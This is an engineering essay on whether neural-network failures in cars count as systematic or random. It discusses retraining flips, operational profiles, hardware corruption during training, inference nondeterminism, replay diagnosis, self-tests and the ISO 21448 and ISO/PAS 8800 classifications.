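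Naming "the weights" as the cause is always correct but doesn't help anyone who has to repair them. Littlewood and colleagues offer a more useful approach, which they developed for ordinary software. If a change to a program makes some formerly failing demands succeed, they treat that set of demands as the fault that the change removed. This definition doesn't refer to the programmer's mistake, and it works equally well for a network. The umbrella fault is the set of encounters that the old network got wrong and the retrained network gets right. Nobody has to find the weight responsible, but the approach depends heavily on whether retraining really removes failures.

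### What retraining removes

Retraining removes some errors and introduces others. Researchers call an input a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two ResNet-152 image classifiers trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but their answers differed on 10.4%. If the gains and losses are equal, replacing one network with the other breaks about 5.2% of the answers and fixes as many, with no change in accuracy. Even upgrading from AlexNet, a much weaker design, to ResNet-152 produced negative flips on 3% of the images.

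Most errors, however, recur from one training run to the next. In another pair of runs by Yan and colleagues, the new network was wrong on 30.29% of the images, and 6.44% of all images were negative flips, which the old network had classified correctly. The old network had therefore also failed on nearly four fifths of the images that the new one got wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, negative flips would have made up about 21% of all images. Some images are evidently hard for any network of this design and training, while failures on others depend on chance differences between runs.

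Yan and colleagues reduced the movement by adding a penalty during training that keeps the new network close to the old one, with extra weight on images the old one got right. This cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and hardly changed the error rate.

Language models lose correct answers in the same way. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of openly available models with seven to nine billion weights. Each model always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect its answers. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Depending on the pair of versions, the old model had solved between 43 and 125 of the HumanEval programming problems, and the new one failed on 10 to 17 of those.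 On MBPP, another set of programming problems, the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old versions had solved.

These were full version updates, so the losses are weak evidence of how many detections a carmaker would lose by adding a few thousand umbrella pictures. A greater concern for the carmaker is that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain which answers were lost. Developers would therefore miss some losses if they rechecked only the low-confidence cases.

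Adding a class is also risky. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that each new class reduces the distance between neighbouring classes, so a slight shift of the boundary can overturn a correct, confident answer. If a carmaker teaches the network to recognise people on electric scooters, it could stop recognising some ordinary pedestrians. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes the same difficulty for safety engineers. In ordinary software, they usually design the measures against different risks so that they do not interfere with each other, but in a network, data added to address one risk can disturb the measures against another.

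The claim that retraining changes the answer is therefore correct, but the definition requires that a modification *eliminate* the failure. Retraining can do this for one picture of a pedestrian under an umbrella, yet it may leave the overall error rate unchanged. The failures are still not random, because each new error is as repeatable as the one it replaced. But the label "systematic" is less reassuring here than for a program in which correcting one line leaves the others unchanged. Even for ordinary programs, Littlewood and colleagues recommend that a conservative assessor treat the program as new after any fix, since a bad fix can do unlimited harm. That advice fits a retrained network even better, because retraining can change all the weights at once.

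### When two scenes give the same picture

In some cases, no change to the weights can help. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands beside an unlit road, and the camera is too insensitive to record any difference between the coat and the darkness behind it. The network then receives exactly the same image as it would from an empty roadside.

Suppose this picture arrives 1,000 times and a pedestrian is present on 10 of those occasions. A deterministic network gives the same answer every time. If it reports no pedestrian, it is wrong 10 times. If it reports a pedestrian, it is wrong 990 times, and the car brakes unnecessarily each time. More training data may change which answer the network gives, but no deterministic network given only this picture can make fewer than 10 errors.

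The premise about repetition needs correcting here, because the same picture does give the same answer, but that answer is wrong only some of the time. The premise about modification still holds if engineers may modify the whole car, for example by fitting an infrared camera or stronger headlights, or by making the car drive more slowly at night. IEC 61508 refers to modifying the design and does not restrict this to the software, so the failure is still systematic for the car even though nobody can train it out of the network.

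### Failure region and operational profile

The argument from determinism still holds after these tests, with some corrections, but it does not explain why the failures look random. They look random because nobody knows which inputs will arrive next, or which of the untried ones would cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) make this point about software in *Software Reliability and Dependability*. They explain that "systematic" describes the mechanism by which a fault becomes a failure, not the sequence of failures that a user sees. In his slides for the software engineering conference ICSE (2005), Littlewood wrote that "'Systematic' here does not imply 'deterministic'".

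The formal version needs two ingredients. The failure region F is the set of inputs on which a given network gives an unsafe answer. The operational profile P gives the probability of each input x in actual use. If X is the next input to arrive, the probability of failure is

P(X ∈ F) = the sum of P(x) over all x in F

The weights determine F, and the roads, weather and people determine P. Every input x is either in F or not, so the only randomness in the formula is in which input X arrives.

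Littlewood and colleagues give an example with only five possible demands and four programs that a team might have written.

| Demand | Probability of the demand | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.99 | works | works | works | works |
| x₂ | 0.001 | fails | works | works | works |
| x₃ | 0.004 | works | fails | fails | works |
| x₄ | 0.0045 | fails | fails | fails | works |
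| x₅ | 0.0005 | works | works | works | fails |
| Probability of failure | | 0.0055 | 0.0085 | 0.0085 | 0.0005 |

Program 4 fails about once in 2,000 demands, at unpredictable times and always on x₅. It is by far the best of the four. If x₅ becomes twenty times as common, at the expense of x₁, Program 4 fails with probability 0.01 and becomes the worst, though its code is unchanged. Similarly, a network that fails to detect people under umbrellas becomes more dangerous when the carmaker starts selling in a rainier country. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket as a real case, in which a small change in operational profile from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software.

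Several groups have applied the formula to neural networks. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) equates the error rate of a trained network under its operational profile with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021) replaces the sum with an integral, which suits continuous inputs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines failure probability the same way and counts every incorrect response as a failure.

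That last choice is too broad for many safety functions. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a network that detects stop signs. A safety-related failure occurs only if the network misses a real sign, and it violates the safety target only if the component also gives no warning that the network's output may be wrong. Detecting a stop sign where there is none may annoy the driver, but it does not belong in this F.

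The dark coat requires another adjustment because that picture is only partly in F. One can give each picture x a weight w(x), the fraction of its occurrences in which the network's answer is unsafe, and add up P(x) × w(x) over all pictures. For most pictures, w is 0 or 1. For the dark roadside, it is 0.01 if the network reports nobody. These probabilities are hard to estimate for a real car.

### How a network's failure region differs

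Deciding whether an input belongs to F requires knowing the correct output for it. Littlewood and colleagues note that this usually takes a specification complete enough to judge the output for every possible demand. For a reactor protection system, engineers can write most of that specification as limits on temperature and pressure. Nobody has written a rule for identifying pedestrians that covers a person behind a glass door, a child inside a costume and a shop-window dummy on a trolley. The formulas for networks assume that a correct answer exists for each input. In practice, developers rely on people to label images, and those people make mistakes. ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists incorrect labels as one of the primary causes of errors in learning.

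Developers of an ordinary program can at least aim for an empty failure region. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a fault-free program never fails, and for a small program with a precise specification, a mathematical proof may come close to showing that it has no faults. Developers of a pedestrian detector can never know that F is empty, and they usually have good evidence that it is not, since the network gets some of the test pictures wrong. Kläs and colleagues also consider remaining systematic faults likely in components built from data.

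The shape of F also makes it hard to find. Faults in ordinary software tend to cluster, so testers know where to look. Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis of a numerical library in which typically 80% of the components had no defects, and add that errors are more likely at the limits of a parameter's range. A neural network has no comparable components, because every picture passes through the same layers. Its failure region can also lie very close to inputs it handles correctly. Clause 8.5.3 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes changes to a picture, too small for a person to notice, that produce a completely different answer. An attacker has to calculate most such changes, but ordinary noise or a hardware failure can sometimes have a similar effect.

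A pedestrian may therefore be inside F in one picture and outside it in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. An engineer watching the display sees the detection flicker, much as it would if a cable were loose. Ordinary programs can also have scattered failure regions. Littlewood and colleagues report an experiment by Ammann and Knight, who reran failing programs with slightly altered inputs and found that the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. The developers of a network, however, have no code to read that would show them which kind of failure region it has.

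### Three sources of chance

Chance enters through the inputs a network happens to receive and through its training. Developers start from random weights, show the examples in random order and use whatever pictures they happened to collect. Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", in contrast to classical ones. This is true of the process that produces the weights, but the finished network is a fixed function.

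Eckhardt and Lee's model separates these two sources. It treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that a team might have written. Littlewood and colleagues explain the model using the five demands above, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 of drawing programs 1 to 4. The difficulty of a demand is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on it, which is 0.7 for x₄, 0.3 for x₅ and zero for x₁. Averaged over the random choice of both program and demand, the probability of failure is 0.0058, although none of the four programs has exactly that probability.

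For ordinary software, the population of programs is mostly imaginary, since no company hires many teams to write the same program. For a network, a developer can actually sample that population by repeating the training with different random starting weights, as Yan and colleagues did. The sampling ends when the developer picks one set of weights and copies it into every car. ISO/IEC TR 5469 says that both systematic and random errors can occur during training, but "random" cannot mean the same there as in "random hardware failure", because an unlucky sample becomes a repeatable defect in the whole product line.

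The last source is noise or missing information that leaves the right answer undetermined, as with the dark coat. Machine learning researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Training on more of the same kind of input does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, as in the umbrella gap, comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it.

| Source of chance | When it acts | What reduces it | Usual name |
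|---|---|---|---|
| The arriving input | At every encounter | Limiting where and when the car drives | Aleatoric to a reliability engineer; machine learning usually takes the input as given |
| Random choices in training | Once, before the developer copies the weights | More data, or averaging several networks | Epistemic |
| Noise or missing information in the picture | At every affected picture | A better or additional sensor | Aleatoric |

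Aleatoric uncertainty can cause systematic failures, so the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not match the one between random hardware failures and systematic failures. In the dark coat example, the uncertainty is aleatoric, but no hardware has broken, and a change of design would remove the failure. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric also depends on what the engineers hold fixed. If the network has to work with the existing camera, the uncertainty about the coat is irreducible, but a company that is still choosing the camera can reduce it by paying for a better one.

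### Ten thousand cars

The source of chance matters even when two problems cause similar numbers of failures. Suppose 10,000 cars with identical weights each drive 400 hours a year, for a total of four million hours. If their weight memory has no error correction and suffers dangerous bit flips at 800 FIT, the illustrative figure from the hardware budget, the fleet would average 3.2 dangerous flips a year. If each car also has a one-in-a-million chance per hour of meeting a pedestrian whom the network misses because of an umbrella, the fleet would average four misses a year. An analyst who saw only the yearly totals could not tell the two problems apart.

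A bit flip affects one car. The other 9,999 would detect the same pedestrian, and so would the damaged car once it has reloaded its weights. The blind spot is in every car, so any of them will miss the pedestrian in the triggering scene. Reloading the weights does not fix the blind spot, so the carmaker has to update the whole fleet.

The timing also differs. Bit flips in different cars are nearly independent, so they spread fairly evenly over the year. The umbrella failures happen when it rains, perhaps several in one city on the same evening. Daniels and Tudor give an extreme example of a shared trigger, a program that mishandles 29 February. A copy started on 1 March 2016 runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020, along with every other copy. They also object to treating a million copies that run for one hour as equivalent to one copy that runs for a million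 hours. The fleet could collect a million hours in three dry summer months, and those hours would show almost nothing about how the network handles umbrellas.

Chance in training has a different effect. Suppose nine training runs in ten produce a network with no umbrella problem, and one in ten produces a network that misses such a pedestrian once in 100,000 hours. If each car had its own separately trained network, about 1,000 cars would have the defect, and the fleet would suffer about four misses a year. If all the cars share one network, the expected number is still four, but the actual average is either zero or 40 a year, depending on how that network's training run turned out. Adding more cars with the same weights does not reduce this uncertainty.

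## Failures with mixed causes, and how to diagnose them

A faulty chip can also corrupt a training run. When the developers copy the damaged weights into every car, random hardware damage in a data centre becomes a defect of the whole product line. To classify such cases, engineers can ask what happened physically, whether the failure repeats, and what would remove it, though the answers sometimes point to different classifications.

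### A faulty chip in the training cluster

Training a large network occupies thousands of chips for weeks. If one of them miscalculates without reporting an error, the training algorithm uses the wrong value to adjust the weights. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied this on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because they failed tests for silent data corruption. They trained identical language models on a faulty machine and a healthy one at the same time, using software that fixes the order of the instructions, so any difference between the results came from the hardware.

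When Ma and colleagues compared the results of each part of the network, three of the faulty machines showed no errors, while the worst got about 2.9% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. The errors often came in bursts. They never changed the gradient, the calculated direction in which training should move the weights, by more than 5.1% of its size. But over many steps the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine, even though the training loss (the measure of error that developers watch) looked nearly the same. One machine computed everything correctly for about 450 steps before its weights began to drift.

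Faulty hardware can change a model's weights without making the model less accurate. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would have if the training examples had been shuffled with a different random seed. The exception was a machine on which the loss jumped near the end of training. Its model scored zero on a set of reading questions on which the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%.

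A carmaker would not release a network that scores zero, so a more worrying outcome is a network that passes its accuracy tests but has a blind spot caused by the fault. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) later studied which faults do lasting harm by injecting them into two small language models during training. They found that a fault's immediate effect is a poor guide to its lasting effect. Faults in the values that determine which earlier words the model takes into account hardly moved the loss at first, yet left the largest deviation at the end. Faults in several other parts caused big jumps, which later fault-free steps gradually evened out. They therefore calculate the first group of values twice and only monitor the size of the others, which adds 1.65 to 6.76% to the running time. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge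 in LLM Training*, repeat the latest training step whenever the change in the weights looks suspicious. Both methods rely on the fault being intermittent, since a permanent one could give the same wrong value twice.

It is hard to say how common this is. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model to silent corruption. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) lists 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, in a job on about 32,000 GPUs under a category that includes both silent corruption and numerical problems. Both counts leave out corruption that nobody noticed.

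This kind of blind spot is systematic for the car, even if the error in the data centre never recurs. Replacing the car's chip does not help, and replacing the one in the data centre only protects networks trained later. The developers have to replace the weights, either by retraining or by going back to a copy saved before the damage.

The developers' accuracy tests are still valid because they measured the damaged weights. They would not be valid if the damage occurred after the tests, for example while someone copied the file. A checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, can detect that later damage, since a changed file almost always gives a different number. It cannot reveal corruption from training, because the developers calculate it from weights that are already damaged.

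### A bug that depends on the load

Software bugs can cause errors that look as random as those from broken chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded the answers of its language model Claude in August and early September 2025. At first, Anthropic struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback.

The first bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests over the servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The bug had not changed, but twenty times as many requests triggered it. Follow-up requests usually went to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. The second bug, a misconfiguration, occasionally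 put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and Anthropic's software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable ones. With certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of inputs processed together), the method returned completely wrong results. A workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for a different problem had been hiding this bug. In that earlier problem, some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they gave different results for which token was the most probable. In August, the engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the earlier problem, and this exposed the compiler bug.

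The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug also came and went with unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The failure was still systematic, because no hardware had broken, new chips of the same type would have failed in the same way, and Anthropic fixed it by changing the design to use an exact method. Its triggering condition included other people's requests, which no single user could see. The evidence is weaker for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug there and removed the code as a precaution.

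Batch size can vary even in a car, where no other users share the hardware. Some detectors first propose image regions that may contain objects and then examine them all together, so the batch size depends on how busy the street is. A compiler bug that appears only with 33 regions would make the car miss pedestrians in crowds of a particular size, and an engineer who replayed the scene with one pedestrian removed would find nothing wrong.

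### Different answers to the same question

Batch size can change an answer even when the compiler works correctly. Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

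When 0.1 is added to a huge number, it can be too small to change the total and disappears, so the order of additions can affect a sum. A chip divides long sums among its many cores, and how it divides them depends on the batch size. When a language model is answering requests, users see varying answers because the load on the server changes, and the batch size changes with it. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, since the same batch gives the same result every time, bit for bit.

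To measure the effect, the company gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had it always choose the most probable token. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the software routines with ones that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new routines were slower, and in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation.

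Nothing failed here, because Queens is in New York City. In the camera network, a tiny difference matters when a pedestrian's score is almost exactly at the threshold for braking. If the threshold is 0.5, one order of addition may give 0.5001 and another 0.4999. Always adding in the same order would make the result repeatable, but the network might then miss the pedestrian every time. The underlying weakness is that the network gives a real pedestrian such a low score, and developers have to change the network or the threshold to correct it.

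Language models' outputs usually vary between runs because their developers want them to. The software draws each next token at random according to the calculated probabilities. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value called the seed, so the same seed reproduces the same draws if everything else is equal.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability 2% and the correct one with probability 98%. The failures look random and even have a well-defined frequency, but they come from the weights and the sampling rule, and only a change to one of these removes them. They are therefore systematic by the IEC 61508 definition. Unlike the umbrella failures, however, they become rarer with identical copies, provided that each copy has its own seed. If three copies vote, at least two of them give the dangerous answer with probability

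3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

or about one time in 850. The vote backfires when the model is usually wrong. If the dangerous answer has a probability of 60%, it wins the vote about 65% of the time. Always choosing the most probable token has a more extreme effect, since it removes the 2% failure entirely and makes the 60% failure permanent.

### A worn camera

Hardware damage outside the chip that runs the network can also lead to a wrong answer. Suppose that after some years of heat behind the windscreen, a few hundred pixels in one car's camera always read bright. The training pictures all came from new cameras and had no such speckles, so the network misses a pedestrian it would have detected in a clean picture.

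The camera's worn pixels are a random hardware fault, and a new camera of the same type restores the function. The developers could also remove the failure by adding speckled pictures to the training data. The miss required both the worn pixels and the gap in the training data, so neither is the sole cause.

A hypothetical example shows why engineers should record both causes. In the fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 400 hours a year, suppose 1% have speckled cameras. The network misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours with a speckled camera and once in a million hours with a clean one. Each year, the fleet then has four misses in the 40,000 hours driven with speckled cameras and about four in the 3.96 million hours driven with clean ones. A carmaker will overlook a cheap repair if it counts all eight as network errors, but if it blames the cameras for half of them, it may never find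 out that a little more training data could have made the speckles harmless. As with bit flips, the share of camera faults that are dangerous can change with every update of the network.

Engineers also cannot assume that cameras wear out independently, because those in cars of the same age in the same hot region may develop speckles in the same summer. If an attacker flips bits in memory, the faults are not random at all, because the attacker chooses where and when they occur.

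### Replaying the failure

The wrong answer itself is a weak clue to its cause. Even a dangerous error most likely comes from the network, although *Characterizing DNN Failures Between Algorithmic Inaccuracy and Transient Hardware Faults* evaluated 30 networks and found that up to 95% of the misclassifications due to the networks' own inaccuracy were not safety-critical. If a network gets 2% of pictures wrong and 5% of those errors are dangerous, it makes a dangerous error on one picture in a thousand, whereas the car in the earlier hardware budget had one bit flip in 12,500 hours of driving.

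Replaying the failure gives better evidence. Suppose a car did not brake for a pedestrian and the driver swerved just in time. The engineers can proceed as follows:

1. Save the picture, the tracking data from earlier pictures, the software version (including the compiler), the batch size, any random seed and a checksum of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. Run the same input again on the same device.
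3. Run it on a reference device, a healthy one of the same type with the same software and the released weights.
4. Compare the intermediate values of the two runs, layer by layer.
5. Try nearby inputs, such as the next few pictures or the same picture slightly shifted or brightened.

The engineers should calculate the checksum of the weights in memory before anyone restarts the car, because a restart reloads the weights and erases the evidence of a flipped bit. If the checksum differs from that of the released weights, the memory has a fault or an update went wrong. The engineers can then reload the weights and repeat the check. Reloading clears a soft error, but a stuck memory cell will usually produce another mismatch. If the first checksum was correct, the two replays narrow down the cause.

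| Same device | Reference device | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer returns | Wrong answer returns | Weights, software, design of the chip, or a picture with too little information |
| Wrong answer returns | Correct answer | Permanent fault in the car's chip |
| Correct answer | Correct answer | Soft error that has vanished, intermittent defect, or something missing from the record |
| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Different settings or order of arithmetic, or a faulty reference device |

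If both devices repeat the wrong answer, the car's chip is probably not at fault, but the engineers still have to find out whether the problem is in the weights or the software. They need to test on a different type of processor with a different compiler, since a second device of the same type would share the compiler's bugs. Anthropic's engineers, for example, had a short program that triggered their compiler bug on Google's TPU chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors. If the wrong answer persists on every processor, the engineers should check the picture and the weights.

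When the two devices produce different results, comparing their intermediate values can help engineers find the cause. Tiny differences throughout a layer suggest that the devices did the arithmetic in a different order. A few enormous values that first appear in one place suggest a flipped exponent bit, and engineers can use the layer where they appear to identify which calculation to examine.

Testing similar pictures shows how far a weakness extends. If the reference device misses the pedestrian in every variation, the network probably has a broad gap, as with the umbrellas, and the developers need more data. If it misses only the original picture, the score probably lies near the threshold. To check whether a worn camera contributed, engineers can copy its speckles into pictures from a healthy camera and see whether the network starts to miss people. They can also paint the speckles out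 of the original picture. If the network then detects the pedestrian, that is further evidence that the speckles contributed.

Developers of large language models already use this kind of replay during training. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google's engineers expected silent corruption to affect their training every week or two and used repeatable computation to find the faulty machines. The system for a later model, described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums of intermediate values from each device. This cut the time to find a faulty chip from many hours to a few minutes. The system replayed about 0.25% of steps and confirmed hardware corruption in 6% of those, or about 15 of every 100,000 training steps. Most of the suspicious steps therefore had some other explanation.

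*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a similar approach, using repeatable test calculations to check single machines and replays to reproduce faults that involve several. However, an alarm alone does not show what kind of fault caused it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes checksum comparisons that were introduced mainly to catch defective GPUs but also exposed several bugs in the training software.

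### When a replay misleads

A correct answer on both devices is the hardest result to interpret. A replay cannot reproduce a soft error in an intermediate value. The engineers can detect it afterwards only if the car saved checksums of the intermediate values during the original run, as Google's system does. Without them, the engineers cannot tell a soft error from a software bug whose triggering condition nobody recorded.

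Angione and colleagues report that silent corruption does not recur consistently from one test run to the next. If an intermittent defect spoils one run in a hundred, engineers need about 300 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it again. That figure assumes the conditions are the same, but a chip that miscalculates on a hot motorway may work correctly in a cool workshop.

Measuring a failure can suppress it. Ma and colleagues found that one faulty machine produced wrong gradients at every step under light monitoring but very few errors when they compared every part of the calculation. They suspect that the comparisons left the chips less busy. Anthropic's compiler bug, a software fault, also behaved differently under debugging tools, so a failure that disappears under observation is not evidence of a hardware fault.

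Records may be incomplete for good reasons, such as privacy. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen bad answers, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. A carmaker that stores street pictures of identifiable people faces the same conflict between privacy and diagnosis, and a car also has limited storage.

Harmless numerical differences cause false alarms. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) reports that 44 calculations gave identical bits on every repetition on one GPU, but warns against assuming this for other hardware. Engineers who compare different devices usually have to allow some tolerance, which hides small faults if it is too generous and flags healthy chips if it is too strict. Checksums on matrix products also need a tolerance, and Ma and colleagues found that these checksums did not reliably detect the corruption on their faulty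 machines. They concluded that repeating the calculation may be the best way to detect it. For the car, a moderate tolerance is less of a problem, since the flips that do the most damage also produce the largest differences.

### Self-tests with stored pictures

A car can be tested for hardware faults before they cause a failure. The developers store a few images with the outputs that a healthy chip produced for them. Whenever the car starts, or during idle periods, the chip processes these images and the software compares its outputs with the stored ones. The input and the weights are known, so a different output points to a fault in the device.

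The choice of test pictures strongly affects how many hardware faults a test reveals. A pedestrian with a score of 0.99 may still be detected on a badly damaged chip, while one with a score of 0.51 can be missed after a slight disturbance. Kundu and colleagues tested this idea in *Toward Functional Safety of Systolic Array-Based Deep Learning Hardware Accelerators*, which Murphy and his co-reviewers discuss. They selected the pictures for which the network's highest class score was lowest, then injected faults that made the network misclassify 5% of pictures. Ten random pictures revealed 25% of the faults, and the ten selected ones revealed 100%.

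The figure for random pictures is lower than one might expect. If each fault spoils 5% of all pictures, ten random pictures should reveal 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the faults on average. The success of the selected pictures suggests that different faults tend to spoil the same difficult ones, so a random set that happens to contain few of those will reveal fewer faults than average.

The 100% figure applies to the faults the researchers injected. They tested a network with only three hidden layers on small images, such as handwritten digits, in ten classes. A larger network and dataset gave similar results, but Camposano, a reviewer, considers it an open question whether the method would work for cars. Cunningham, another reviewer, wanted a comparison with the self-test circuits that manufacturers already build into chips.

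Such circuits can also miss faults that the current weights do not expose. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) proposes one that tests a grid of multiplying units each time the chip loads a new block of weights. On the image classifier ResNet-50, the tests had covered 88.7% of the possible faults after the first layer, and coverage levelled off after the seventh. A test that finds no fault is strong evidence that the grid works correctly with its current weights, but an undetected fault may still affect the next block. Stored pictures and their recorded answers also depend on the weights, so developers should replace both whenever they retrain the network.

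A start-up test misses a soft error that comes and goes during the drive, and it may pass a chip that fails only when hot. The stored pictures do not come through the camera, so the test cannot detect worn pixels. It also cannot detect a gap in the training data. If the network has always missed a person under an umbrella in one of the pictures, the stored answer for that picture is "no pedestrian", and the chip passes the test by missing the person again.

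## Whether a wrong prediction is a fault at all

If a network misses a pedestrian but the chip running it passes its self-test, the chip is working correctly, and the network may be exactly what the carmaker ordered. Suppose the developers promised that the network would detect the pedestrian in 999 out of 1,000 encounters, their tests supported that figure, and road records confirm it. One evening a car misses somebody and does not brake. The chip, software and weights all match the released versions, and the developers had predicted a miss in about one encounter in a thousand.

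If a fault is a defect or an abnormal condition, it is hard to find one here, because such misses are normal for this network. It is also unclear whether the network has failed, since its requirement allows one miss in a thousand and only a record of many encounters can show a violation. Yet the car drove towards a person without braking, which emergency braking is meant to prevent.

### Harm without a malfunction

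ISO (2022) has a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO 26262 assumes that a car would be safe if it did what its designers intended, and covers faults that make it do something else. ISO 21448 covers cars that have none of those faults but are still dangerous, for example because they cannot perceive their surroundings well enough. ISO notes that this is particularly relevant to machine learning.

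Under the standard, the danger comes from two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification means that the designers left something out or specified the wrong thing. ISO's example is a cruise control that follows the car in front too closely because its specification of the distance is incomplete. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor or the accuracy of a classifier.

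Neither an insufficiency of specification nor a performance insufficiency does any harm until a triggering condition activates it. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a driving scenario that starts the hazardous reaction. In its example, a car on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The triggering condition is whatever makes the sign look like a vehicle, and the performance insufficiency is the car's inaccurate perception.

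In the running example, the triggering condition is a pedestrian under an umbrella in the car's path, and the insufficiency is the network's inability to recognise such people. The kind of insufficiency depends partly on the specification. It is a performance insufficiency if the specification mentioned umbrellas and the network still fails to recognise people under them, and a specification insufficiency if umbrellas were left out.

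ISO counts a limit as an insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or prevents the car from dealing with foreseeable misuse. Until someone has established this, ISO calls it a "potential" insufficiency. The same weights may therefore be insufficient in a car that relies on the camera alone but harmless in one whose radar reliably detects people under umbrellas, whereas a stuck memory cell is a fault in both cars.

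ISO also defines intended behaviour as what the developer considers normal, given the limits of the components and technology. Under this definition, the carmaker's one miss in a thousand is arguably intended behaviour. ISO 21448 can still address it, because the standard can apply even when nothing has deviated from the design.

### The three classes in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI in cars. Its scope lists three sources of dangerous behaviour in an AI element: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. In the camera network, an output insufficiency would be a list of pedestrians that omits the person under the umbrella. If a programmer swapped the red and blue channels before passing the picture to the network, that would cause a systematic error. A flipped exponent bit would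 cause a random hardware error.

The term "output insufficiency" comes from ISO 21448, where it means the wrong output an element produces when a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in that element. An output insufficiency may endanger someone by itself or only in combination with others, for example when the radar also misses a pedestrian that the element failed to detect.

According to the introduction to its final draft, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to handle malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to handle functional insufficiencies. It also covers AI unrelated to perceiving the road, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance, which ISO 21448 does not cover.

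For insufficiencies, ISO adds a model of how they arise. Clause 6.7 in ISO's final draft covers a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, an article from a testing and certification company, illustrates the chain with an animal that is missing from the training data because the specification was insufficient. When such an animal appears on the road, the network may overlook or misclassify it, and the car may hit it. The umbrella case has the same steps:

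1. Nobody asks for umbrellas when specifying the training pictures (root cause).
2. The trained network cannot recognise people under them (insufficiency).
3. A pedestrian with an umbrella steps into the road (triggering condition).
4. The network's list of pedestrians lacks this person (error, here an output insufficiency).
5. The car does not brake (hazardous behaviour of the vehicle).

An ordinary programming mistake would follow the same path, with a wrong line of code in place of the gap in the data. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) describes even a systematic hardware failure as always present in the hardware and set off by an outside trigger. The chain helps find causes, but it gives no reason to treat insufficiencies as a separate class.

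Simkin (2021) presented an earlier scope of the ISO specification that listed functional insufficiencies, "classic systematic faults" and random hardware faults. The word "classic", which the published scope dropped, allows insufficiencies to be read as a newer sort of systematic fault. In February 2026 ISO marked the specification for revision, and on 7 October 2026 it registered the first part of a successor series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. That part's proposed scope mentions only "AI errors", but it is meant to define the vocabulary for the whole series, so the three classes may well reappear there.

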